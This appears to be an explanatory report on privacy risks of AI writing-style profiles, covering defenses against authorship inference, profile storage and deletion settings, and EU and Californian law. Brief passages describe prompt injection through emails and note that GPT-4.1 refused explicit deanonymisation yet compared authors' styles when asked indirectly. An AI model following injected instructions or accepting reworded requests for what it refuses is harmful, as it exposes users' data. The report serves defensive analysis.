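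A digital signature can protect more messages with less effort. Nora's email program uses a secret key stored on her device to calculate a signature from the exact text of each message. Tom's program checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone changes "Thursday" to "Tuesday" after Nora signs, the check fails. A thief who has only her style profile can't produce a valid signature, however well he imitates her writing.

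A digital signature shows that someone used Nora's key, not that she wrote the message. If her email program signs everything automatically, it will also sign what her assistant sends, including a message that an intruder told the assistant to write. She could instead require a PIN or a tap on a physical security key for each message, which would stop the assistant from signing alone. But if she approves sixty drafts a day, she may not read them all closely, and she could easily approve a fraudulent request written in her usual style.

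## Technical ways to make a profile reveal less

The habits that make a draft sound like Nora also help to identify her as its author, so a profile that hides her style completely cannot reproduce it. Developers can still lower the risk by rewriting text, storing less of it, or using the profile for fewer tasks. Most experiments tested rewriting, and they mainly measured clues in what people wrote about. There is far less evidence on ways of storing a profile. When researchers let the attacker adapt, much of the protection usually disappeared.

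### What it costs to neutralize a profile

Style neutralization means rewriting a text or a profile to remove features that mark its author. In *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, Arefin and Hammad (2026) measured how much it damages imitation. They used the past tweets of each of 250 Twitter users from a public dataset as a profile. Claude Sonnet 4 reworded one tweet per person to suit the profile. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether Claude's version or the user's own tweet seemed more personal to that user.

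Of the two judges, GPT-4.1 chose Claude's version in 57 percent of cases and Gemini chose it in 43 percent. These opposite leanings average out to 49.7 percent, so that figure isn't good evidence of a perfect imitation.

Claude then rewrote the profiles, removing demographic clues and details of private life, making cultural and niche references more general, and turning slang into formal prose. Another model checked the results, and Claude revised any profile that still looked identifiable. With these neutralized profiles, the judges chose Claude's version only 13.0 percent of the time. They also found that 94.8 percent of the neutralized profiles kept their original meaning.

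A small test with 15 postgraduate students had a similar result. With the original profile, five thought the model's tweet sounded more like the user, seven chose the real tweet and three chose both. With the neutralized profile, 14 chose the real tweet and nobody chose the model's alone.

Neutralization made imitation worse in the experiment, but Arefin and Hammad did not test whether it made users harder to identify. The rewriting removed slang from every profile, but 48 percent still contained details of the person's private life, down from 82 percent. It removed content as well as style, so the fall to 13.0 percent does not measure the effect of removing style alone. Results might differ for emails, which are longer and more formal than tweets.

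A developer could neutralize only part of a profile, starting with the rarest habits. Suppose Nora has three habits, which one colleague in four, one in ten and one in fifty share. If the habits are independent, about one person in 2,000 has all three:

1/4 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1/2,000

If about five people in a firm of 10,000 match every habit in a user's profile, removing the rarest habit could raise that number to about 250. The assistant's drafts would lose only one of the habits that make them sound like the user. Real habits tend to occur together, so the privacy gain would probably be smaller.

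### Rewriting text before others see it

A writer can also edit identifying features out of a single text before publishing it. Zhang and Zhang tested this against their own agent for identifying journalists. In their guided rewriting, a model changes the features that the agent reported as identifying the author, such as specialist terms or sentence structure.

| Version of the article | Finding one known reporter's articles (F1) | Right author in the top three, with no list of suspects |
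|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewriting | 0.561 | 1.2% |

Guessing would score about 0.5 in the middle column, so guided rewriting removed most of the agent's advantage. An ordinary paraphrase removed much less of it because it often kept the sentence structure. Zhang and Zhang used embeddings to check that the meaning had stayed largely the same, but they acknowledge that the rewriting could be better.

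This was close to the best case for the defense, since the rewriting model had full information about what the attacker was looking for. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts, for example by putting the reporter's known articles through the same rewriting and comparing the results.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tried to stop models from guessing traits such as age and location. TRACE, one of the two parts of their defense, has a model guess the trait and explain its reasoning, picks out the words that seem to matter most, and asks a model to rewrite those parts. It repeats this up to five times. In one example, "a bloke in Montreal" becomes "a person in a city".

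The other part, RPS, adds a string of characters to the end of the text without changing the rest. A program finds the string by trial and error, keeping changes that make the attacker's model more likely to begin its answer with a refusal. The program needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, so the researchers could use RPS only against open models.

The table shows how often models guessed traits correctly from real Reddit posts:

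| Attacker's model | Original posts | After TRACE | After TRACE and RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 21.4% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 34.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 30.0% | Not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.9% | 32.9% | Not available |

TRACE worked best on traits that people reveal through specific details. On invented comments, it cut one model's accuracy at guessing location from 74 to 7 percent, but at guessing income only from 51 to 41 percent. Accuracy for sex fell from 79 to 53 percent, which is close to chance. The clues to these traits are mostly in the content, so the results are weak evidence of how well TRACE hides style.

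TRACE's rewritten texts scored 87 out of 100 in a model-based evaluation of meaning, readability and invented details. RPS hardly changed the meaning, but the string of odd characters it adds would look strange at the end of an email.

RPS became much weaker when the attacker adapted. On the invented comments, it reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 54 to 2 percent, but accuracy rose to 27 percent when the attacker cut a few characters off the end of each text. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 57 percent to zero, then rose to 34 percent after GPT-4o cleaned the text. An attacker could also switch to a model that ignores the string. Yan and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks on TRACE alone.

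Many people already have simpler rewriting tools on their phones and computers. *No Innocence in Styling* (Soumik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested the ones in Apple Intelligence and Microsoft Copilot. Rewriting made it harder for models to infer a writer's emotions. It also made misinformation detectors less accurate, so the same tools could help someone get false claims past a moderator.

The choice of setting can matter a lot. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) reports how well several programs recognised emotions in everyday dialogue. For anger, one program's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 98 to 36 with Apple's Professional setting, but only to 87 with Concise. For joy, the same program scored 92 on the original text, 91 with Professional and 96 with Concise. An attacker might recover some of the lost accuracy by training a program on rewritten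 text. A complaint that no longer sounds angry may also be less effective. Both studies measured emotion, so they don't show whether these tools hide who wrote a text.

### How well people protect themselves

People are not very good at spotting what a text reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short comments by invented people and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer. Each comment revealed one trait. Participants recognised it 48 percent of the time on average, compared with 40 percent for random answers. They did best on location, at 67 percent, and worst on occupation, at 21 percent.

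The researchers then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. Only 28 percent of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the trait. ChatGPT, given a simple prompt, succeeded with 50 percent. Rescriber, a tool that removes personal information, succeeded with at most 24 percent, but its makers designed it to catch explicit details such as names.

Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. One person rewrote "Even eating out feels like luxury now" as "Lately, I find eating out to be a very rare treat", and the model could still infer a middle income. Another replaced "shakshuka" with "the tomato and egg dish", which hid that the writer was born in Jerusalem. Among 124 rewrites examined more closely, paraphrasing worked 37 percent of the time and making a detail more general worked 67 percent of the time. The researchers had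 tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so these figures are useful only for comparing methods.

Participants judged strangers' comments, and might have noticed or cared more if the writing had been their own. But the clues were mostly in the content, which is easier to notice than habits of style. A product that shows Nora her profile and asks her to remove anything too revealing would rely on a skill that most people lack.

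### Changing what the assistant stores and where

A thief who broke into the provider's systems could not reach a profile stored on Nora's own laptop. *It’s Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) points out that people can now cheaply train and run a model of their own style on consumer hardware. It calls this a huge gain for privacy, but warns that the same technology makes it easier to impersonate others.

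An adapter stored on a laptop would still put Nora's habits into every draft, and malware could copy the adapter. The drafts may also be worse, because a laptop cannot run the largest models. As a compromise, a large online model could write a plain draft and a small local model could rewrite it in her style. Small models have had mixed success at imitation. InMyStyle hardly captured its author's style, but the fine-tuned model in *IMPersona* often fooled people who knew the writer.

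Encryption protects a stored profile from anyone who copies the file without the key, including a thief who could otherwise turn stolen embeddings back into text. It does not affect the quality of the drafts. But the assistant has to decrypt the profile to use it, so encryption does not stop an intruder who has logged in as Nora or a malicious tool that gets the assistant to pass the profile on. If the provider holds the key, it can read the profile too, and a court can order it to do so.

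Separate profiles for work and private life would keep Nora's employer from seeing how she texts her partner. They could also improve her drafts, since CIPHER did worse on summaries when it learned a single preference for every kind of document. A thief who got both profiles might still be able to link them, since Agarwal and colleagues built a system that could match one person's texts across genres.

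Storing a short description instead of writing samples usually makes the assistant's drafts worse, as the PROSE experiments found. The privacy gain is less certain, because in the small test with ten bloggers, models identified the writer at only slightly different rates from descriptions and from samples.

In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what such descriptions preserve. They invented 50 users with detailed personalities and ways of communicating, and generated 2,500 conversations between them and an assistant. Models then condensed each user's conversations into a "persona skill", a readable file that other assistants can load. The files kept much of the users' style and personality across all three models and all three methods tested.

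They also tried removing personal information from the conversations or disguising it in the finished file. This mainly suppressed surface habits of communication and left much of the person's background and personality exposed. That is almost the opposite of what Nora would want from a style profile, because drafting depends on the surface habits and she would probably rather delete the notes on her personality.

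Xiang and colleagues also tested a way to trace stolen files. It plants a hidden signal in the persona skill, which later shows up in an assistant's answers, so the owner can detect unauthorized use. The signal was weaker when the file was made with a method that summarized the person more abstractly. Tracing can help only after a theft, since it does not stop anyone from reading the file.

Differential privacy adds carefully measured randomness to a calculation. It guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. If each of Nora's emails counts as one record and ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so an adapter trained this way would reveal very little about whether a particular email was in the training data. But her style appears in all her emails, and for 100 emails together the limit is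 e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The developer could instead treat everything she has written as a single record, but then the adapter would have to come out nearly the same with or without her writing, so it could not sound like her. Differential privacy works best for learning about a group while hiding its members, so it is poorly suited to a profile meant to describe one person.

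### Limiting when the assistant uses the profile

An assistant does not need Nora's style to find a free hour in her calendar or book a hotel. If it loads the profile only when it drafts a message, a malicious booking tool has no profile to steal, though a malicious writing tool could still get it. SPORE and *InferPriv* propose similar limits but do not test them.

The assistant could also check its replies for personal information before it sends them. Li and colleagues tested three defenses of this kind against UMPeek, their attack that works out a user's preferences from an assistant's choices:

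- PrivacyChecker considers whether it is appropriate to share the information in that context.
- The Theory-of-Mind defense considers how the person asking could use the reply.
- Stateful Counterfactual Exposure Control compares each choice with the one the assistant would make without personal information. It adds up the differences over a series of requests and withholds further choices once they pass a threshold.

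UMPeek could send up to 16 follow-up requests and choose each one based on the replies that got past the defense. The averages below and the 38 percent are calculated from the published scores.

| Defense | Average recovery (F1) | Compared with no defense | Score on multiple-choice tasks | Score on tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyChecker | 0.32 | About 65% | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Theory-of-Mind | 0.44 | About 90% | 0.68 | 0.39 |
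| Stateful Counterfactual | 0.19 | About 38% | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The strongest defense did noticeably worse on the multiple-choice tasks than the other two. Relaxing its threshold made the assistant more useful, but no setting both stopped the leak and kept the assistant as helpful as it was without a defense. Most of the protection came from comparing choices with and without personal information, and removing the running total made little difference to it.

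These experiments tested preferences, such as a vegetarian diet, and the best defense would not work well for writing style. A program that compared Nora's drafts with plain ones would find differences in almost every sentence, and withholding those differences would turn off the feature she wanted.

A provider could instead limit what outsiders can ask. A cap on requests would have to be very low, since UMPeek needed at most three requests per fact on commercial memory services. Blocking suspicious requests is also unreliable. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 typically refused an explicit request to deanonymize an author, but would often compare an article's style with known authors' styles. Limiting who gets personalized drafts may protect style better. Tom already knows how Nora writes, so the assistant could write to him in her style and to strangers in plain prose.

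### Checking the whole system

An assistant can leak a profile even when each of its parts seems safe. Salha-Galvan and Xu (2026), in *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property*, argue that auditors should therefore test the whole system as well as the model. They describe four overlapping kinds of leak:

- **Data access:** the assistant retrieves or passes on more than the task requires, as it would if it sent Nora's profile to a calendar tool.
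- **Inference:** it works out something sensitive that she never told it, such as a health problem.
- **Behavior:** its drafts or choices let other people see what it knows.
- **Composition:** several harmless pieces of information become revealing together, as they might if Tom and a colleague compared their emails from her.

They want audits to follow long series of interactions, examine what passes between the parts of a system, and test for indirect leaks. Audits should also measure usefulness along with privacy, because an assistant that knows nothing about its user protects privacy but can't tailor its responses.

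Their paper reports no experiment of its own, but the UMPeek results support its argument. The two defenses that judged each reply separately looked much stronger after the first reply than after 16 follow-ups. The argument also helps in judging companies' privacy claims. A provider may truthfully say that its model has differential privacy or did not memorize anyone's emails, but neither claim covers a profile that the assistant reads each time it writes a draft.

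Outsiders would find a full audit difficult because only the provider can see what its system retrieves and passes between components. Salha-Galvan and Xu acknowledge that even a thorough audit gives no formal guarantee.

### A design for an email assistant

Suppose a company wants to build an assistant that drafts Nora's emails in her style and reveals as little as possible. It could store the following, subject to any legal duty to keep or delete data:

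| What | Where | How long | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences that Nora typed herself | Her laptop, plus an encrypted backup to which only she has the key | Until she changes them | All drafts |
| Up to 15 writing habits, in separate lists for work and private email | Her laptop and the same backup | Three months, then a new list replaces the old one | Drafts to people she has written to before |
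| Past emails, as examples | Her existing mailbox | The assistant discards its copies after each draft | Drafts to the same person |
| Edit log with the assistant's draft and the version she sent | Her laptop | Seven days | Updating the lists of habits |

The lists would contain habits such as "opens emails to colleagues with 'Morning'". They would leave out judgments about the user's character, other people's names, and her rarest habits unless she asks to keep them. The edit log would not record typing times or sentences she typed and then deleted, such as "You've ignored me twice now".

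When Tom writes to ask about the March figures, the assistant would work in four steps:

1. An online model reads his email, looks up what it needs and writes a plain reply. It has no access to the profile.
2. A small model on Nora's laptop rewrites the reply using her work habits and up to three of her past emails to Tom. This model has no tools and cannot send anything.
3. A program checks that the new version has not added any facts or copied private details from the old emails.
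4. Nora reads the draft, changes it if she wants to, and sends it.

A stranger would get the plain reply after Nora approved it. If the stranger's email contained hidden instructions, the online model might follow them, but it would have no style profile to reveal. Instructions in an email from someone she knows could reach the local model through the plain reply. There, they could at most change a draft that Nora still has to approve, although she might miss the change on a busy day.

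Short storage times would limit what a thief could get. If Nora edits 20 drafts each working day, an edit log that the assistant never deletes would hold about 10,000 drafts after two years. A seven-day log would hold about 100. But with the shorter log, she would also lose records that might help her prove that a message was forged.

The small local model is probably the weakest part of the design. If its drafts were poor, the company might move the rewriting to its own servers, which would then receive the list of habits and the sample emails for every draft. Nobody has tested this combination of measures, so the company would need to check how well outsiders could identify Nora from her drafts and whether she still found them useful.

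Some risks would remain even if every part worked. Tom would still see her style. Someone who took over her unlocked laptop could write as her, and a list of 15 habits could still help identify her in a small department. The greatest risk is her mailbox, because anyone who gets into it can build a new profile from years of her writing.

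## Rules and settings for keeping, deleting and sharing profiles

An assistant may keep what it learned from an email after the user deletes the email. Most of ChatGPT's privacy settings remove a text or stop future access to it, and only a few remove a description based on that text. European and Californian privacy laws also cover such descriptions, but with gaps. OpenAI has published no retention rules for its writing-style feature, so the nearest evidence is its rules for chats, connected apps and general memory.

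### One email to delete

Suppose Nora writes to Tom: "Sorry about the muddled notes. My new tablets make me drop words." She then asks ChatGPT, which can read her Gmail, to help with a follow-up. ChatGPT now has a chat that quotes the email and a saved memory that she takes medication. It may also have a note on her style, saying that she "leaves out small words". A week later, Nora wants to delete all of this.

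The table shows what each step would do, based on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| What Nora does | Effect on the text | Effect on notes drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the email in Gmail | Her copy goes, but Tom's stays | None |
| Disconnects Gmail | ChatGPT loses access to her mailbox, but chats that used it stay | None |
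| Deletes the chat | It disappears at once, and OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions | A separately saved memory stays |
| Deletes the saved memory | The chat stays | The memory goes, but a log of it may last 30 days |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | None | ChatGPT refers to the information less |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | The chats stay | OpenAI deletes what ChatGPT remembered from past chats within 30 days, but saved memories stay |
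| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The chats stay | What the memory summary shows goes |

Neither of the last two settings is certain to remove the note about small words. Turning off "Reference chat history" covers what ChatGPT remembered from chats, which may not include a habit it picked up directly from Gmail. "Delete and turn off memory" covers what the summary shows, and OpenAI says the summary can omit details.

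The note could also come back if Nora turns Memory on again, because OpenAI says ChatGPT may then create new memories from chats still in the history. She therefore has to delete the sources as well as the notes, and should do both before turning Memory back on.

If ChatGPT saved the follow-up as a file in her Library, she could easily overlook that copy, which remains after she deletes the chat. In an Enterprise workspace, OpenAI may keep a deleted Library file in backups for up to 30 more days. Archiving a chat doesn't delete it, and OpenAI says any app data in the chat stays with it.

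ChatGPT used to offer a synced index, a searchable copy of a connected account that it prepared in advance. OpenAI announced that it would disable individual users' indexes on August 14, 2026, and start deleting their contents. It retired the administrator-managed version on October 16, but did not say in the notice what happened to the data already in it. Connecting Gmail no longer creates a personal index automatically.

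Some copies can be kept indefinitely. OpenAI's 30-day limit does not apply to a chat that it has already "de-identified" by removing the link to Nora's account. De-identification protects her style less than her name or address, because a long enough chat still shows her writing habits. An adapter trained on her email would also be a lasting copy unless the provider retrained it, but OpenAI is not known to train adapters for individual ChatGPT users.

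### Training on text from Gmail

OpenAI says it does not train its "generalized models" on data taken directly from connected Google apps, or on "derivations" of that data. A style profile drawn from Gmail looks like such a derivation, so the rule seems to cover it.

But the rule has three exceptions: conversations that a user submits as feedback, text that the user pastes or uploads, and data included in ChatGPT's response. The third could matter a great deal because every draft in Nora's voice is a response. If she leaves "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI might train on drafts that reproduce her style without ever training on the profile itself. Turning the setting off excludes app data from training, even when it appears in a conversation. The term "generalized models" also does not make clear whether OpenAI could train a model for one person.

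OpenAI says a limited number of staff and contractors can read users' content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

### Which rules cover the writing-style feature

OpenAI's help pages do not answer this. In November 2026, its index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, listed nothing about writing style, although it also left out the article on memory. The company launched a Privacy Center on September 21, but it mainly explains existing settings and links to them.

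How easily users can control a writing-style profile depends partly on whether the feature stores a summary or searches old emails for each draft. A summary stored like custom instructions would be the easiest to control, since OpenAI includes custom instructions in a user's data export and deletes them within 30 days after the account is deleted. However, changing custom instructions affects only future conversations, and earlier versions remain in the chat history.

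As a rough test, Nora could disconnect her apps, then ask ChatGPT for the same email to Tom several times in regular chats and several times in temporary chats with personalization turned off. If "whilst" kept appearing only in the regular chats, ChatGPT would probably be using something it had stored about her. The test would not show where it was stored, because the word could come from a memory, an old chat or her custom instructions. ChatGPT's Sources panel might help, but OpenAI says it may not show every factor that shaped a response.

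### What other companies keep

Other companies' published retention periods also mostly cover conversations. In 2025, Google deleted Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but kept chats for up to three years once human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them. Microsoft kept conversations with its consumer Copilot for 18 months by default. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them, and otherwise for 30 days after deletion.

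Apple and Meta offer ways to avoid storing users' text. According to Axios, Apple handles the requests it can on the user's device and sends harder ones to servers that use the data only to answer them. Meta has begun to offer an "Incognito Chat" that works similarly, though its ordinary AI chats can be used for personalization. Axios notes that Apple's approach can limit the history available for personalization, which would also make it harder to build a detailed style profile on its servers.

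*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion piece on the OECD's website, suggests that providers could delete conversation histories automatically after three months. The piece does not discuss descriptions drawn from those conversations, such as style profiles. An assistant that updated a style profile every week could keep a record of a user's writing habits for years while deleting every chat on time. To prevent this, a deletion rule would have to give the profile its own expiry date or require the provider to rebuild it from whatever text remains.

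### What European law lets a person demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more than most of these settings do, because it applies to any information that relates to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. So "leaves out small words" and "lacks confidence" would both be Nora's personal data, although she wrote neither.

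The GDPR also defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. A note that Nora lacks confidence fits that definition better than a count of her commas. But the comma counts are still personal data while linked to her account, so her right to see them does not depend on whether they qualify as profiling.

Nora can ask for a copy of the profile and have errors corrected. She can also have it erased in some cases, for example if the provider relied on her consent and she withdraws it. The provider normally has a month to respond. It can refuse erasure if it needs the data for a legal claim.

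The wording of a deletion request could matter. If a user asks OpenAI to erase one email, the company could argue that its description of her writing style is based on other emails. Asking it to erase the description itself avoids the question of which email it came from.

Erasure may also extend to an adapter. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, said that a model built to provide information about the people in its training data is not anonymous. Its example was a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to mimic their voice. An adapter that mimics one person's prose seems very similar, though the opinion does not mention writing style.

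A note that Nora is "more careful when writing to Tom" relates to both of them, so in principle Tom also has a right to ask for it. But OpenAI would have to find the note in somebody else's account, and disclosing it could infringe Nora's privacy.

### Why portability leaves out the best part

The GDPR also gives people a right to data portability, which lets them take their data to another service in a machine-readable form. This right covers only data that the person "provided" to the company, and only if the company processes it based on consent or a contract.

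Under guidelines that Europe's privacy regulators adopted in 2017, the data a person has "provided" include data that a company observes as the person uses its service, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker. They exclude what the company works out from those data, such as a credit score.

Nora's typed preference "sign off as N" would be portable, and her edits to drafts probably would be too. "Makes requests indirectly" would not be, because the assistant inferred it. This limit makes some sense as competition policy, since it lets customers leave without making a company give its own analysis to a rival. But the inferred part would be the most useful to another assistant, and Nora would most want to check it. She can still get a copy through her right of access, though not necessarily in a form that another assistant can load.

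### Sensitive facts that nobody stated

The GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not process this data unless the person explicitly consents or another specific exception applies.

A 2022 Court of Justice ruling, in case C-184/20, extended these rules to facts that can be inferred from data. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The court held that publishing a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. An edit log in which a man changes "my wife and I" to "my husband and I" also reveals his sexual orientation indirectly.

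It is harder to say whether writing style counts as sensitive data. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying them for someone else, so data can be sensitive even when the inference from it is uncertain. Applied without limit, this reasoning would make almost any long sample of writing sensitive, since repetition and misspelling are weak signs of Alzheimer's disease. The court has not said how weak a sign can be, or whether it matters that the company never tries to draw the inference.

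Connecting a whole mailbox creates a more immediate problem. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court held that when a company collects data in bulk without being able to separate the sensitive items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules. Nora's mailbox contains her message about the tablets and probably other people's health news, and she can consent only for herself.

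Writing style might count as biometric data, which the GDPR defines to include behavioral characteristics that can identify someone. The regulation's stricter rules for such data apply only when a company uses the data to uniquely identify a person. They would not cover a profile used for drafting, but they might apply if an employer used the word counts in that profile to find out who wrote an anonymous complaint.

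In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited most of the special categories to data that reveal a trait directly, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The published proposal omitted that limit, but under it information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A firm that bought style profiles without names might then claim that the GDPR did not apply to it. That claim would depend partly on how well stylometry can identify the writers. The proposal cannot change the law until the European Parliament and the EU's member states agree on a text.

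### Manipulation, typing and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of a profile but has few rules about keeping one. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could cover a system that tricked Nora out of her savings, but probably not one that used her profile to sell her a cheap assertiveness course, even if she bought it.

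A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. Low confidence is not on that list.

The Act also bans AI that uses biometric data to infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission's February 2025 guidelines, inferring emotion from written text does not rely on biometric data, but inferring it from the way a person types does.

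This ban can cover some uses of an edit log but not others. It would apply if Nora's employer concluded that she was angry from how long she held down each key, but not if it drew the same conclusion from her deleted sentence "You've ignored me twice now." Yet the sentence is far better evidence of anger, since the study that detected emotions from keystrokes followed only a dozen people. The ban might also not cover a system that detected tiredness from typing, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

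The time of an edit is harder to classify. A record that Nora rewrote an email at 11:40 at night reveals something about her working day but almost nothing about her typing rhythm. A developer who wants to avoid the ban could store only the draft and the final version, as CIPHER does. The developer would still have duties under the GDPR, which protects Nora's deleted sentence whether or not it is biometric data.

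### California's gap

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a company uses them to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends, attitudes or abilities. The state's attorney general confirmed in a 2022 opinion that people can ask to see these inferences even if the company generated them internally. The company does not have to reveal trade secrets, such as how it made them.

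The right to delete is weaker because it covers only information that a business has "collected from" a person. On a plain reading, this excludes the business's own conclusions. The right to correct inaccurate information has no such limit. A Californian might therefore be able to see "lacks confidence" in a profile and dispute it, but not have it deleted if the company insisted that it was accurate.

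The law is better suited than most to unusual forms of storage. Since 2025, it has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. That could cover an adapter and perhaps embeddings. The law's definition of biometric information includes keystroke patterns that contain identifying information, so that definition would cover a detailed typing log but not the words Nora deleted.

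California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use such systems have until January 2027 to comply. The rules require notice and, with some exceptions, a chance to opt out when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. They could cover rejecting an applicant because software judged her writing unconfident, but they don't cover drafting an email. The state's law on companion chatbots, also in force since January 2026, deals mainly with suicide prevention, the protection of minors and telling users they are talking to AI. It doesn't limit what a chatbot remembers.

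### Apps and employers

Deleting a profile from the provider does not delete copies already shared with other companies. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may share relevant memories with a connected app if Memory is on and sharing is permitted. The app's maker then handles them under its own privacy policy. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, ChatGPT may also pass relevant parts of a user's instructions to the developers of third-party plug-ins. If a calendar company received "sign off as N" this way, Nora would have to ask that company to delete it.

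An employer can have more control over a work account than the employee does. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* says that administrators may be able to view, export, keep or delete prompts, files, outputs and chat history, depending on the organization's settings and the law. Administrators may also opt in to sharing the data with OpenAI to improve its models. The list does not mention style profiles. If the employer exports Nora's chats before she deletes them, the employer's retention rules apply to the copy.

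Access also depends on the plan. In ChatGPT Business, administrators do not automatically get access to members' private conversations. In an Enterprise workspace, only an owner can create the credentials needed to access sensitive compliance data.

A personal account can also become a managed one. If Nora signed up with her work address and her employer later claims the address's domain, the employer's administrators may gain access to data in the account. Since October 2026, OpenAI has given people in this position seven days to export their conversations before they must move their personal workspace or deactivate it. Nora would do better to sign up with a private address.

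### Moving a profile to another assistant

People can already move some of what an assistant has stored about them without relying on the right to portability. To import memories into Anthropic's Claude, a user asks the old assistant to list what it has stored about them and pastes the answer into Claude. This can carry over inferred traits, which the right to portability doesn't cover. Nora, for example, could ask her assistant for its inference that she "makes requests indirectly".

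The result is less reliable than a proper export. The old assistant may omit things or state a guess as a fact, and the new one has no emails to check it against. If Nora pasted in "does not apologise", Claude might follow it for months although it came from a single deleted apology. She would also have two profiles to delete. But she would see the text before pasting it and could remove anything she didn't like, which is more than most settings allow.

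### When a court stops deletion

A court can override a provider's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally have deleted. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI confirmed it had been keeping deleted and temporary chats since then, which angered users who thought those chats were gone. OpenAI said the order did not change how it used chats for training.

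OpenAI's duty under the order to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but it still had to hold some of the chats it had already saved. The order covered conversations, not memories or profiles, though the saved conversations would include any drafts ChatGPT had written in a user's voice. Someone who deleted a style profile while the duty was in force could therefore have left behind many samples from which it could be rebuilt.

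European law might not have prevented this. The GDPR lets a company refuse erasure when it needs the data to defend a legal claim, and OpenAI was the defendant. It also lets a company keep data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member-state law, so a US order would not qualify on its own.

### When the company is sold

If a chatbot company goes bankrupt and sells its service, users' data moves to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

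That exception depends on knowing who is under 18. A service that judged age partly from writing could make the mistake Lee's study found and transfer the chats of a teenager who writes formally.

A ban on selling style profiles would achieve little unless it also covered the chats, because a buyer could derive new profiles from them. If the ban covered only the chats, the buyer could still receive profiles that the old company had already made.

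If a company's privacy policy promised not to transfer personal information, US bankruptcy law requires the court to appoint an ombudsman and hold a hearing before approving a sale that breaks the promise. The law defines personal information mainly as contact details that consumers supplied for personal or household purposes, along with other information that could identify them. It is unclear whether a style profile would count, and one from a work account probably would not.

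California doesn't treat a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a "sale" of data if the buyer takes over the business and keeps using the data as the old company promised. The buyer must honor existing opt-outs. If Nora's provider were for sale, she would be safest deleting her profile and chats at least 30 days before the deal closed and asking for written confirmation that any description drawn from them had also been deleted.
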